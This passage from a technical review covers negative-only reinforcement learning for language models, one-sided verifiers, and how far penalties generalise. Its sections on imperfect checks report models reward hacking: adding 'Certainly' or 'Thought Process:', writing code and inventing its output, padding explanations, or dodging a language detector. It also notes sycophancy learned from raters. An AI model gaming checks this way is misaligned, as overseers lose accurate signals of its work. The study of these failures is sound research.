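As the success rate rises, Weighted-REINFORCE shifts towards rewards, while Yu and colleagues' version keeps the ratio of rewards to penalties at one to ten. In a group of eight with seven right answers, Weighted-REINFORCE gives total rewards of 0.7 and a penalty of 1, compared with 0.26 and 2.65 in Yu and colleagues' version. The shift towards rewards may help to stabilise Weighted-REINFORCE. Yu and colleagues' own solution is to adjust the balance during training.

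Yang and colleagues' method, EntroPIC, adjusts the balance automatically. It compares the current entropy H with a chosen target and computes

α = K_p (H − H_target) + K_i × (sum of earlier differences)

where K_p and K_i set how strongly it reacts to the current difference and to past ones. For tokens with a probability above 0.95, it multiplies rewards by 1 + α and penalties by 1 − α. With their settings of K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.01, suppose the entropy is 0.3, the target is 0.1, and the earlier differences add up to 5. Then α is 0.25, so rewards on these tokens grow by a quarter and penalties shrink by a quarter.

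In the comparison above, EntroPIC reached an average accuracy of 58.7 and solved 77.0% of the problems at least once, ahead of both GRPO and NSR. A negative-only version could weaken its penalties when entropy rose too high, but it would have no rewards to bring entropy back down.

In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO and saw entropy surge between steps 10 and 80, driven mostly by answers with negative advantages. Performance later stopped improving. Their method, QAE, penalises failures only in groups where more than 60% of the answers are right. In other groups, it rewards successes and ignores failures.

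For example, if six of the eight answers in a group are right, QAE penalises the two failures and ignores the successes. If three are right, it rewards those three and ignores the five failures. This matches the earlier finding that a failure carries the most information when the model rarely fails. In practice, about 80% of answers had no effect on the update.

On AIME 2024, QAE raised DAPO's pass@1 from 39.7 to 48.2, while pass@16 barely changed (71.2 against 71.6). The improvements were smaller on AIME 2025 and AMC. Adding QAE to one other entropy-control method didn't improve pass@1 on AIME 2024.

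An ablation separately tested dropping the penalties on hard prompts and dropping the rewards on easy prompts. With DAPO's usual clipping, which lets the probability of rewarded tokens rise by up to 28% per batch, dropping only the penalties gave nearly the full benefit. With a 20% limit, low entropy became the bigger danger, and dropping the rewards mattered more. So penalties on hard prompts are the main problem when entropy is already prone to rise, as it is in negative-only training.

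### New solutions or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use its existing ones more often. Negative-only training might seem better suited to teaching new ones, because it pushes the model away from what it already does.

Tang and colleagues counted the most new word sequences with NSR and the fewest with PSR, which might seem to support this. They also measured "sharpening", the share of sequences in an answer that had appeared in earlier correct answers, and found it highest with PSR and lowest with NSR.

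These scores measure wording more than method. If a model rewrites "let p be the original price" as "call the starting cost p", the count of new sequences rises even though the mathematics is the same. Garbled text also raises the count, while a new proof written mostly in familiar phrases could add little to it. A more informative version would count new sequences only in solutions with valid reasoning and a correct answer.

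Yu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect heavier penalties to encourage exploration. In GRPO, the pushes on unsampled answers cancel out, but when penalties outweigh rewards, the logit of each unsampled answer rises in proportion to its current probability. In a group of eight with four right answers, dividing the rewards by ten makes the advantages add up to −3.6. A step of size 1 then raises the logit of an unsampled answer by 0.036 if its probability is 0.01, but by only 0.000036 if its probability is 0.00001. The mechanism therefore mostly helps solutions that the model was already fairly likely to find, and it pushes up wrong answers as much as right ones of equal probability.

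In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dividing the rewards by ten gave higher pass@k than GRPO on all three tests, but at k = 256 it only matched the untrained model. High entropy alone did not explain the benefit over GRPO. Raising entropy to a similar level without regard to which answers were right lowered performance, and the model began to repeat itself.

Even pass@256 can rise without the model learning anything new. If a model has a 0.001 probability of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.003, the chance becomes 54%. NSR's two-problem advantage over the untrained model on AIME 2025 could easily come from a change of this kind.

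Zhu and colleagues conclude that NSR refines what a model already knows instead of adding new behaviours, and Wu, Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the logic puzzles. Xu and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that negative evidence can substantially expand a model's "capability frontier". The most convincing evidence for this would be problems that the untrained model fails in many thousands of attempts but the trained model regularly solves with valid reasoning.

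## Checks whose rejections are reliable and whose passes are not

In most of the experiments so far, the verifier had an answer key. Many tasks have none, and the only practical check can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability.

### Three one-sided checks

Programming problems often come with a few public tests. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the only public test uses the list 3, 7, 5. A program that returns the first number fails, so it is wrong, but a program that returns the middle number passes even though it is also wrong. Problems in CodeContests, a collection of competition tasks, have 1.9 public tests on average, compared with 12 tests in the full set.

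In ZebraLogic puzzles, the model must work out from written clues which features belong to which house. Xu and colleagues check that the answer is a table of the right shape with permitted values, without testing it against the clues. A table that fails this check, for example because a row is missing, must be wrong, but one that passes may still contradict the clues.

For OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, a copy of the same model looks for flaws in each solution. The prompt tells it to reject a solution only if it finds a specific error that changes the answer, and to pass doubtful cases.

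Three measures describe such a check: the share of rejected answers that are wrong, the share of passing answers that are wrong, and the share of all wrong answers that the check rejects. The values below are percentages for Qwen3-4B before training.

| Test set | Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Passing answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | Public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
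| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Format and permitted values | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| OlympiadBench | The model itself | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |

The public tests on TACO and CodeContests catch similar shares of wrong answers, but a pass on TACO is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because TACO is harder. The figures imply that about 62 of every 1,000 TACO answers are right. The tests catch 825 of the 938 wrong ones, so 113 wrong answers pass along with the 62 right ones. On CodeContests, about 250 of every 1,000 answers are right, and only 65 wrong ones pass.

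The perfect scores for code follow from the definition of correctness. A program must pass the full set of tests, which includes the public ones, so a program that fails a public test counts as wrong. Tests can contain mistakes, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, but failed a larger set of automatically generated tests. Only 48% were clearly wrong. Most of the other failures came from faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits.

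### The argument for ignoring passes

The case for negative-only training with these checks has two premises:

1. Some passing answers are wrong, and rewarding them teaches the model shortcuts that satisfy the check.
2. Rejected answers are almost always wrong, so penalising them is safe.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training should penalise rejected answers and leave passing ones unrewarded. To work, this also requires the probability removed from rejected answers to go to right answers rather than to wrong ones that pass.

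Dropping the rewards does not change the direction of the average update, for the same reason that PSR and NSR have equal average updates. In the four-answer example, A and D are wrong, B and C are right, and the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the check rejects A but passes D. With a step of size 1, penalising A whenever the model draws it changes the logits of A, B, C and D by −0.25, +0.15, +0.05 and +0.05 on average. Rewarding B, C and D whenever the model draws them gives the same average changes. Both methods train the model to pass the check more often, and both raise the logit of the false pass D as much as that of the right answer C.

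Single updates differ much more. Rewarding a sampled D raises its logit by 0.9, whereas penalizing a sampled A raises D's logit by only 0.1. With rewards, a few chance draws can therefore make a rare shortcut common. Penalties make this less likely, but they don't change the training objective.

### When false passes do damage

Random errors in the marks are fairly harmless. Suppose a check passes a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, regardless of their content. If the model's success rate is p, its pass rate is

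b + (a − b)p

so raising the pass rate also raises the success rate whenever a is larger than b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO learns when a − b is positive, stays neutral at zero, and gets worse when it is negative. The formula also covers penalties, because rejecting less often means passing more often. All five checks in the table have a positive difference, from 0.91 on CodeContests to about 0.12 on OlympiadBench.

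In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and reversed every test result in a random 20% of groups. The final reward stayed within one percentage point of the reward without errors, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three points. They drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, whereas a weak test passes the same wrong program every time.

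In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added consistent errors to a perfect check for decimal arithmetic. When the check passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early. When the check instead passed every answer containing "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under the perfect check.

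The initial number of false passes did not predict the damage. In another experiment, a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer false passes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

Ordinary weak tests did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, some on the original MBPP tests and others on the larger set of tests. The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the drop. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

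The contrast probably arises because "python" worked on every problem, whereas an incorrect program that passes one problem's tests is useless on the next. The first premise is therefore strongest for checks with a general loophole. Model judges often have one. *Checking the Checkers* reports a run in which 94% of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted.

Loopholes can be subtler than a phrase. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. One check tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision, so the model learned to cite more features than necessary. In the first of two runs, its score on this check reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67.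 Training with an exact check raised quality to 0.87.

### When the rejections are wrong

The second premise fails for many answer checkers. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, which found that 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because the checker could not handle their language, format or notation. Rule-based checkers recognise 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% in general science.

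Rejections can also become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose a check rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. About 96% of the rejected answers are wrong when the model is right 25% of the time, but only half are wrong when it is right 90% of the time.

If these mistakes are random, training still moves in the right direction. Here a − b is 0.8 at both success rates, so fewer rejections mean more right answers. As shown earlier, when the success rate is 90%, the average gradient from a wrong answer is nine times as large as the one from a right answer. The penalties on wrong answers therefore outweigh those on right answers, although each update contains more noise.

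Consistent false rejections are different because they penalise a particular kind of right answer. Egashira and colleagues tried a check that rejected every answer in English. Their Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and their OLMo model added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. If a check rejects every answer in a whole subject, the model has no way to avoid rejection, and learning in that subject stalls.

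Those runs rewarded the first Chinese answers that passed. Negative-only training couldn't reward them, so it would have to reach Chinese by making English less likely, which also makes garbled text more likely.

Checks that are too strict can also leave a model worse than it started. Arunkumar and colleagues tested one that was wrong 15% of the time about whether the model had cited a feature, and that scored explanations too low on average. True quality ended at 0.68 and 0.65 in two runs, about as low as with the check that the model had exploited. They find that overly generous checks do more damage than overly strict ones for the same amount of misranking, and that result held in a second set of experiments. However, the size of the damage varied widely.

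*Checking the Checkers* describes a method in which a small model reviews only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. The method improved ordinary RLVR by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step 6% slower. The same review would suit negative-only training, where every update comes from a rejection.

### Errors that repeat across a group

Comparing several answers to one prompt does not average out a check's mistakes if the answers share whatever causes them. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, so eight answers provide about as much information about the errors as

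8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent answers. The correlation was high for fractions, square roots and intervals, and close to zero for answers with units attached. Some of it may come from differences in difficulty between prompts, which the study did not separate from shared answer formats.

If all eight answers are right but use a notation that the checker cannot parse, a fixed penalty of −1 makes them all less likely. Group-relative penalties avoid this because they are zero when no answer passes.

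Training only on rejected answers offers no protection when many answers share a mistake and the check passes it. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training without an answer key, where the most common answer counts as right. Of 32 answers, 18 give the same wrong result, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways, so the check rejects 14 answers, including all 10 right ones. Penalising those 14 would make the majority's wrong answer more likely even if that answer received no reward.

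Shen and colleagues trained a second model to judge the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the next most common. This reduced false passes by 73% on the same 92,160 answers. If the model rejects both, every rollout gets a reward of zero, so the group gives GRPO no training signal.

### Errors that the check never catches

Training never penalizes an error that the check always passes, and that error becomes more likely when other errors become less likely. The share of wrong answers among the passes therefore limits how much the check can help. If all the answers for each benchmark were pooled, removing every rejected answer would raise the share of correct ones from about 6% to 36% on TACO and from 25% to 79% on CodeContests, but only from about 50% to 54% on OlympiadBench.

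The results on OlympiadBench fit this calculation. Xu and colleagues' method beat GRPO there by 0.9 points with Qwen3-4B and lost by 0.5 with Qwen3-8B. On the code and logic tests it gained 3.0 to 6.7 points. Xu and colleagues link the gains to the share of errors caught, but that pattern depends mainly on OlympiadBench. ZebraLogic's check catches only 35% of Qwen3-4B's errors, yet the method gained 5.0 points there, compared with 3.6 on TACO, where the tests catch 88%. The ZebraLogic check covers only format and permitted values, so some of that gain may come from better-formed tables rather than better reasoning.

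A check may also catch fewer errors as training proceeds. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of the errors made by weak models but only 17% of those made by strong ones. That comparison used different models rather than one model in training, so it only suggests such a decline.

### Negative-Only Policy Optimization

Xu and colleagues' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), applies the NPO loss to rejected answers and multiplies it by a weight for the whole group. With c passes among G rollouts, the weight is

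(c / G)^γ

γ defaults to 1. Setting it to 0 gives plain NPO, and higher values further reduce the penalties in groups with few passes.

In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a failure's advantage is −c/G. With the default, the weight equals the size of that advantage, c/G. The NPO loss starts with a weight of 1, so NOPO's first step matches the first step of this version of GRPO without the updates from passing answers.

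| Passes out of 16 | Weight on each rejected answer | Total over rejected answers | Total with a fixed penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 |

NOPO's updates are therefore negative-only, but their size uses information about successes.

False passes can still distort NOPO's updates through that weight. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one pass contained only false passes, counting a pass as false if the program failed the larger test set. NOPO would treat the prompts for these groups as ones the model could solve, then move probability away from the rejected programs and partly towards the false passes.

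The NPO loss probably helps less here than on a fixed list. Its weight fades when an answer becomes less likely than under the reference model, but the model rarely samples such answers. Across all fresh rollouts, the average log-ratio between the current and reference probabilities equals the KL divergence, which can't be negative. The ratio can be lower among the rejected answers, so some fading is possible. If the model drifts into text that is very unlikely under the reference model, the penalty on rejected answers can grow to almost twice its initial strength, so the loss may help more in that case.

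### Many attempts and single attempts

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with 16 rollouts per prompt for at most 150 steps. The table shows pass@k for Qwen3-4B, scored with the full set of tests.

| Test set and method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, no training | 25.04 | 33.51 | 41.18 | 51.05 |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.23 | 40.74 | 43.75 | 48.54 |
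| CodeContests, Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.39 | 37.01 | 47.63 | 63.60 |
| CodeContests, NOPO | 26.87 | 40.58 | 50.47 | 66.95 |
| LiveCodeBench, no training | 26.03 | 31.11 | 34.44 | 42.29 |
| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.40 | 33.07 | 36.17 | 41.71 |
| LiveCodeBench, Weighted-REINFORCE | 26.21 | 33.45 | 38.52 | 48.57 |
| LiveCodeBench, NOPO | 25.33 | 33.72 | 39.61 | 50.86 |

With 512 attempts, NOPO scored far higher than GRPO on both benchmarks. With one attempt, GRPO scored 10.4 points higher than NOPO on CodeContests, and NOPO scored slightly below the untrained model on LiveCodeBench. So rewarding passes clearly improved single-attempt accuracy, even though about a fifth of them were false at the start. But GRPO increased the share of false passes on CodeContests, while NOPO reduced it from 20.7% to 16.6%.

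NOPO averaged 52.9 across all five benchmarks at k = 16 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 50.7 for Weighted-REINFORCE and 48.9 for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 52.1, 48.8 and 48.3.

In all these comparisons, Xu and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks and never the full tests or answer keys. The results show what partial feedback can do for a known set of problems, but provide little evidence about new ones.

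With 512 attempts per problem, the model trained with NOPO solved 40 CodeContests problems that the untrained model never solved, and failed on only 2 that the untrained model did solve. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the 40, because doubling the untrained model's attempts from 256 to 512 added fewer than two problems. Xu and colleagues conclude that NOPO reaches solutions that the original model could not find.

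The sampling method offers a simpler explanation for some of them. Xu and colleagues used a top-p setting of 0.8, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their probabilities total at least 0.8. If one token has probability 0.85 and another has 0.15, the model can never draw the second, however many attempts it makes. If training lowers the first to 0.75, the second becomes available. Without this cut-off, the untrained model might therefore have been able to solve some of the 40 problems.

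High pass@k is also harder to use when the only check is one-sided. Someone with 512 programs and two public tests can discard many bad programs but can't be sure which of the rest is right. This filter is useful on CodeContests, where most of the programs that pass are correct, but on TACO, most of Qwen3-4B's passing programs were wrong before training.

### Transfer and ablations

Training on one collection and testing on others gives better evidence of how a model does on new problems. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests and measured its average pass@16 on TACO, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. They also trained it on LiveCodeBench and tested it on the other three.

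| Training set | No training | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7 | 23.3 | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.9 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 31.9 |

NOPO's gains carried over to new problems, but GRPO's did not. CodeContests includes many problems from the Codeforces website, so it may overlap with the Codeforces test, but NOPO also improved on the other two test sets. The transfer results cover only 16 attempts per problem, so they don't show whether single-attempt accuracy improved on new problems.

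The ablation trained Qwen3-4B on TACO and tested it on TACO itself and on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces:

| Method | Pass@16 on TACO | Average pass@16 on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| NSR | 18.4 | 38.7 |
| NPO | 17.8 | 38.5 |
| NOPO, γ = 0.5 | 19.3 | 39.6 |
| NOPO, γ = 1 | 19.5 | 41.4 |
| NOPO, γ = 2 | 18.7 | 39.6 |

Plain penalties produced about two-thirds of NOPO's gain on the other collections, and replacing them with the NPO loss made almost no difference. The group weight produced the rest. With Qwen3-8B, adding this weight to NPO raised scores on all five benchmarks by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

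Entropy could still run away with the group weight. Xu and colleagues monitored entropy in every run and, when it diverged, tested the last checkpoint saved before the divergence.

The ablation also directly tests the claim that rewarding false passes is harmful, because NSR differs from Weighted-REINFORCE only in dropping the small reward for passes. On TACO, where nearly two-thirds of the passes were false at the start, Weighted-REINFORCE scored 18.6 and NSR 18.4, so dropping the reward didn't help. NOPO's advantage over both seems to come from weighting prompts by how many answers pass. A run that combined this weight with plain penalties would show whether the NPO loss is needed, and another that added back a small reward for passes would show whether omitting that reward matters when prompts are weighted.

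## Whether a penalty reaches beyond the wording it was applied to

Surface suppression occurs when a penalty removes particular wordings or answers and leaves the underlying error in place. NOPO's gains on other programming collections suggest that penalties can do more than this, but we can't tell from a rise in overall accuracy which errors the model has stopped making.

### A test in four steps

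In the coat example, the wrong solution took another 20% off the sale price of $80 instead of working back to the original price. After penalising that solution, a researcher could check four things:

| Step | What to check | Sign that the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same output | The model still writes "p = 80 × 0.8 = 64" |
| 2 | A paraphrase with the same error | "80% of $80 is $64, so the coat used to cost $64" |
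| 3 | The same error in a new problem | A town has 9,000 people after shrinking by 10%, and the model says it once had 8,100 |
| 4 | Accuracy overall | The model gets no more of a varied set of problems right |

With surface suppression, the model passes step 1 but fails step 2 or 3. Steps 2 and 3 require counting the error in newly generated answers, because one prepared paraphrase could become rare while others become more common.

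Step 4 also detects penalties that spread too far. If a question gives the full price of $80 and asks for the sale price, 80 × 0.8 = 64 is the right calculation. A model that has learned to avoid multiplying by 0.8 would pass the first three steps but get this question wrong.

### How little removal alone can achieve

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and training removes known wrong outputs with a total probability of m. If nothing else changes, the remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities. These add up to 1 − m, so rescaling divides each of them by 1 − m, and the new success rate is

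p / (1 − m)

If the initial success rate is p = 0.40 and the removed probability is m = 0.001, rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the success rate to 0.4004. PMPO treats this same removal and rescaling as ideal. Even if all the removed probability went to right answers, the success rate would reach only 0.401.

For long outputs, m is far smaller. An output of 500 tokens with an average token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. A hundred million such outputs have a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so removing them all would make no measurable difference.

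Outputs that begin the same way are a partial exception. Lowering the probability of a token after a given opening affects every output that begins with that opening and token, so penalising an early mistake can remove many outputs at once. It does not affect solutions with a different first sentence.

On a new problem, m is zero, because none of the penalised outputs was an answer to it. Yet Zhu and colleagues' NSR raised pass@1 on MATH problems that were not in the training set. Almost any real gain must therefore come from generalisation through shared parameters. The weights that produced the penalised output also help to produce many others. In Deng and colleagues' formula, a penalty on one token affects another more strongly when their hidden states are similar, which suggests when this generalisation happens.

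Improvement on new problems may have little to do with the penalised error. The model could be writing longer solutions or formatting its answers better.

### Tests on paraphrases and reworded prompts

Direct tests with paraphrases are rare and come from unlearning research. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes superficial forgetting, which suppresses one phrasing but leaves equivalent ones intact, from deep forgetting, which suppresses all reasonable paraphrases. The researchers wrote 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained six copies of Llama-3.2-3B on all the answers, using a different order for each copy, and then applied gradient ascent to one of the two compliant wordings.

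In four copies, only the penalised wording became less likely. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. The data and the penalty were the same each time, so whether the penalty affected the other wording depended on the order of the earlier training. This was a small experiment on one model, with a fixed list of answers, and it did not test new prompts. It does show that the loss does not by itself guarantee that penalising one wording will make a paraphrase less likely.

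*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a clearer case of surface suppression. The researchers asked models that had been through unlearning for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, among other questions. When the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording that normally introduces the name.

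Penalties reached further in a study of political narratives. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tried to stop four models with roughly 12 to 14 billion parameters from endorsing the claims that NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine and that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it. They used the models' own endorsements in reply to direct questions as negative examples and supplied no better answers. They then tested the models on direct questions, questions that attributed the claim to commentators, and questions that asked the models to compare the claim with a rival explanation.

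| Type of question | NATO: fall in endorsements | NATO: unusable answers | Taiwan: fall in endorsements | Taiwan: unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74% | 14% | 77% | 4% |
| Attributed to others | 66% | 12% | 68% | 2% |
| Comparison | 70% | 8% | 58% | 2% |

Training used only answers to direct questions, so the effect spread to other questions about the same claim. Some of the fall in endorsements came from broken text, because an unusable answer does not count as an endorsement. The automatic classifier also made errors. On a set of hand-labelled answers, it missed 28% of those that endorsed the claim or presented it as one possible explanation.

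Three of the four training methods included something to preserve normal behaviour, such as a retain loss or a KL penalty. The fourth was plain gradient ascent, which Makovska and Fletcher selected as the best method in three of eight English-language cases. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fall in endorsements with the share of usable answers. Gradient ascent scored 0.07, 0.22 and 1.00 in those three cases. In the case where it scored 1.00, the tokens of unrelated reference answers became, on average, more than a hundred times less likely.

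Penalties on harmful answers also tend to affect harmful answers that were not penalized. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) found that unlearning a limited set of harmful answers lowered the probability of many others. In one unseen answer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The paper attributes this to similarities in how the model represents harmful answers. The unlearning also affected some ordinary wording, such as the phrase "Here's a plan".

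*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) supports this explanation without using penalties. Removing the weights involved in one type of harmful answer also greatly reduced other types. Those weights barely overlapped with the ones the model used for trivia questions.

A penalty can also generalise by suppressing answers altogether. In examples from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), a small model trained with gradient ascent on harmful answers replied to unseen harmful prompts with only blank space. That result passes the first three steps of the test, but a model that responded to hard mathematics problems this way would be useless.

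Models may treat harmful requests as a single category more readily than they do wrong percentage calculations, so these findings don't establish how far penalties on reasoning errors spread.

### Tests on new problems

Studies of reasoning usually report only overall accuracy on new problems (step 4). Tang and colleagues found that negative-only training did worse than positive-only training on the training problems but better on the validation problems. This result and Xu and colleagues' transfer results fit the idea that penalties tie a model less closely than rewards do to the particular problems it trained on.

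However, no study of negative-only training on reasoning seems to have followed one error through all four steps. The gains could come from fixing the penalised errors, from fixing other errors, or from a general change in how the model writes.

The design Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used in *The Generalization Spectrum* could help separate these explanations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems and tested it on variants that had less and less in common with the originals. The table shows pass@1 for GRPO with full rewards, when the model solved about 80% of the original problems.

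| Test problems | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The originals, in Python | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| The originals, in C++ | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| The same tasks told as a new story | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Different problems of the same type | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Problems chosen without regard to type | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Accuracy rose by 0.15 on the problems in the last row, which serve as a control, and by only 0.10 on problems of the same type, so there is no sign that the model learned anything specific to the type. A study of penalties could use a similar control by measuring whether the penalised error declined more than unrelated errors in new problems.

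### The argument that errors can be listed

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that penalties should generalise well because of a basic difference between errors and good answers. The argument has five steps:

1. What makes one answer better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and many qualities that affect one another. No finite set of rules or examples can capture it.
2. An error either occurs or doesn't, and people can check for it without first deciding what the best answer would be.
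3. Errors can therefore, in principle, be listed.
4. Each prohibition rules out some answers and never readmits an answer that an earlier prohibition ruled out.
5. After enough prohibitions, nearly everything that a pre-trained model might still say is acceptable.

The paper concludes that training should concentrate on what people reject. It uses the contrast to explain sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raters who choose the better of two answers often favour the one that agrees with them, so the model learns to agree.

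That explanation is plausible, but the claim that errors are independent of context is weaker. The line "p = 80 × 0.8 = 64" is an error in one problem and correct in another, so a list of errors would have to pair each one with a question and would grow with the number of questions. The paper's example of a factual error concerns the capital of Germany. A rule against naming the wrong capital is short, but applying it requires knowing the right one.

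The fourth step holds for a filter that blocks answers outright, but a penalty only makes an answer less likely, and that effect can reverse. In the earlier example with two wrong answers, penalising the second restored much of the first one's probability.

The final step depends on what the model would produce instead. On the SynLogic puzzles, the models that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained were almost always wrong at the start, and negative-only training did not improve them. A model can also obey every prohibition by giving a blank reply. The paper acknowledges that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and it proposes training on preferences for those qualities.

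It also predicts that more capable models have learned more about what to leave out, and so write shorter, denser answers. But in the one relevant result from negative-only training, Tang and colleagues found that the training made answers longer.

### The objection that there are too many errors

Xu and Fang's case against penalties starts from the opposite premise, that the space of wrong answers is "combinatorially vast".

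*RLCSD* (2026) gives some support for this view. It observes that right solutions tend to use a few standard strategies, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. Its method uses a known wrong solution as a hint when assigning credit to the tokens of other answers. When the hint contained a different kind of mistake from the answer being assessed, about half of the wrong answers received a signal that encouraged them overall, so knowing about one mistake was little help in recognising another.

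Other studies find that errors fall into a few groups. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculations, five categories covered more than 97% of wrong outputs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes.

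This evidence is only partly relevant. A multiple-choice question has few wrong options, which makes agreement more likely. Categories such as "calculation error" are also very broad, and a model that stops writing 8 × 7 = 54 may still get 13 × 17 wrong.

The disagreement is about how far each penalty spreads. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its errors are spread over 600,000 different outputs, each with a probability of one in a million. If every penalty affects only one output, removing 1,000 of them raises accuracy to 40.04%. Now suppose the same outputs fall into six equally common kinds of error, and penalties on a few examples halve the probability of one kind. This removes 5% of the total probability, and accuracy rises to 42.1%.

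The vastness objection holds only if penalties stay close to the outputs they were applied to, or spread to right answers as easily as to wrong ones. For the via negativa argument to hold, the model must represent errors in a fairly small number of groups, penalties must spread within those groups without reaching right answers, and most of the remaining answers must be right.

Results on new mathematics problems, such as Llama's improvement on MATH500 with penalties alone, are evidence against the strongest form of the vastness objection. However, the failures on logic puzzles suggest that the via negativa argument does not hold in general.

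### Which wrong examples teach more

If penalties spread between similar answers, the choice of wrong examples should matter. Hamdan and Yuret compared three kinds of wrong answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using their method of subtracting the scores of a model trained on wrong answers. A near-miss is another option from the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt. An irrelevant answer comes from a different science question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", comes from a different test.

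Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training and 66.3% after training on right answers. Accuracy on new questions reached 81.2% when the wrong examples were near-misses. Increasing the number of near-misses from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that wrong answers must help the model use what it already knows, because a few hundred of them cannot supply much missing knowledge.

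Unrelated text also raised accuracy to about 70%, so some of the benefit did not depend on particular errors. For example, subtraction may cancel the model's general preference for common phrases.

A penalty may not benefit from near-misses in the same way. Near-misses carry the most specific information about an error, but Deng and colleagues' results suggest that penalizing them also puts the largest amount of sound reasoning at risk, unless the training method protects the steps they share with right answers.

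*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* tested plausible wrong solutions with such protection. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write well-formatted solutions that reached a wrong answer through convincing reasoning. A separate reward model and a language-model judge scored how convincing they were. DPO then used these solutions as the rejected answers and the target model's own right answers as the chosen ones, so the training was not negative-only.

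The table gives the average over seven tests, five of them in mathematics. The methods below the second row all started from the model trained with GRPO. The averages are recalculated because the published ones are the sum of seven scores divided by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
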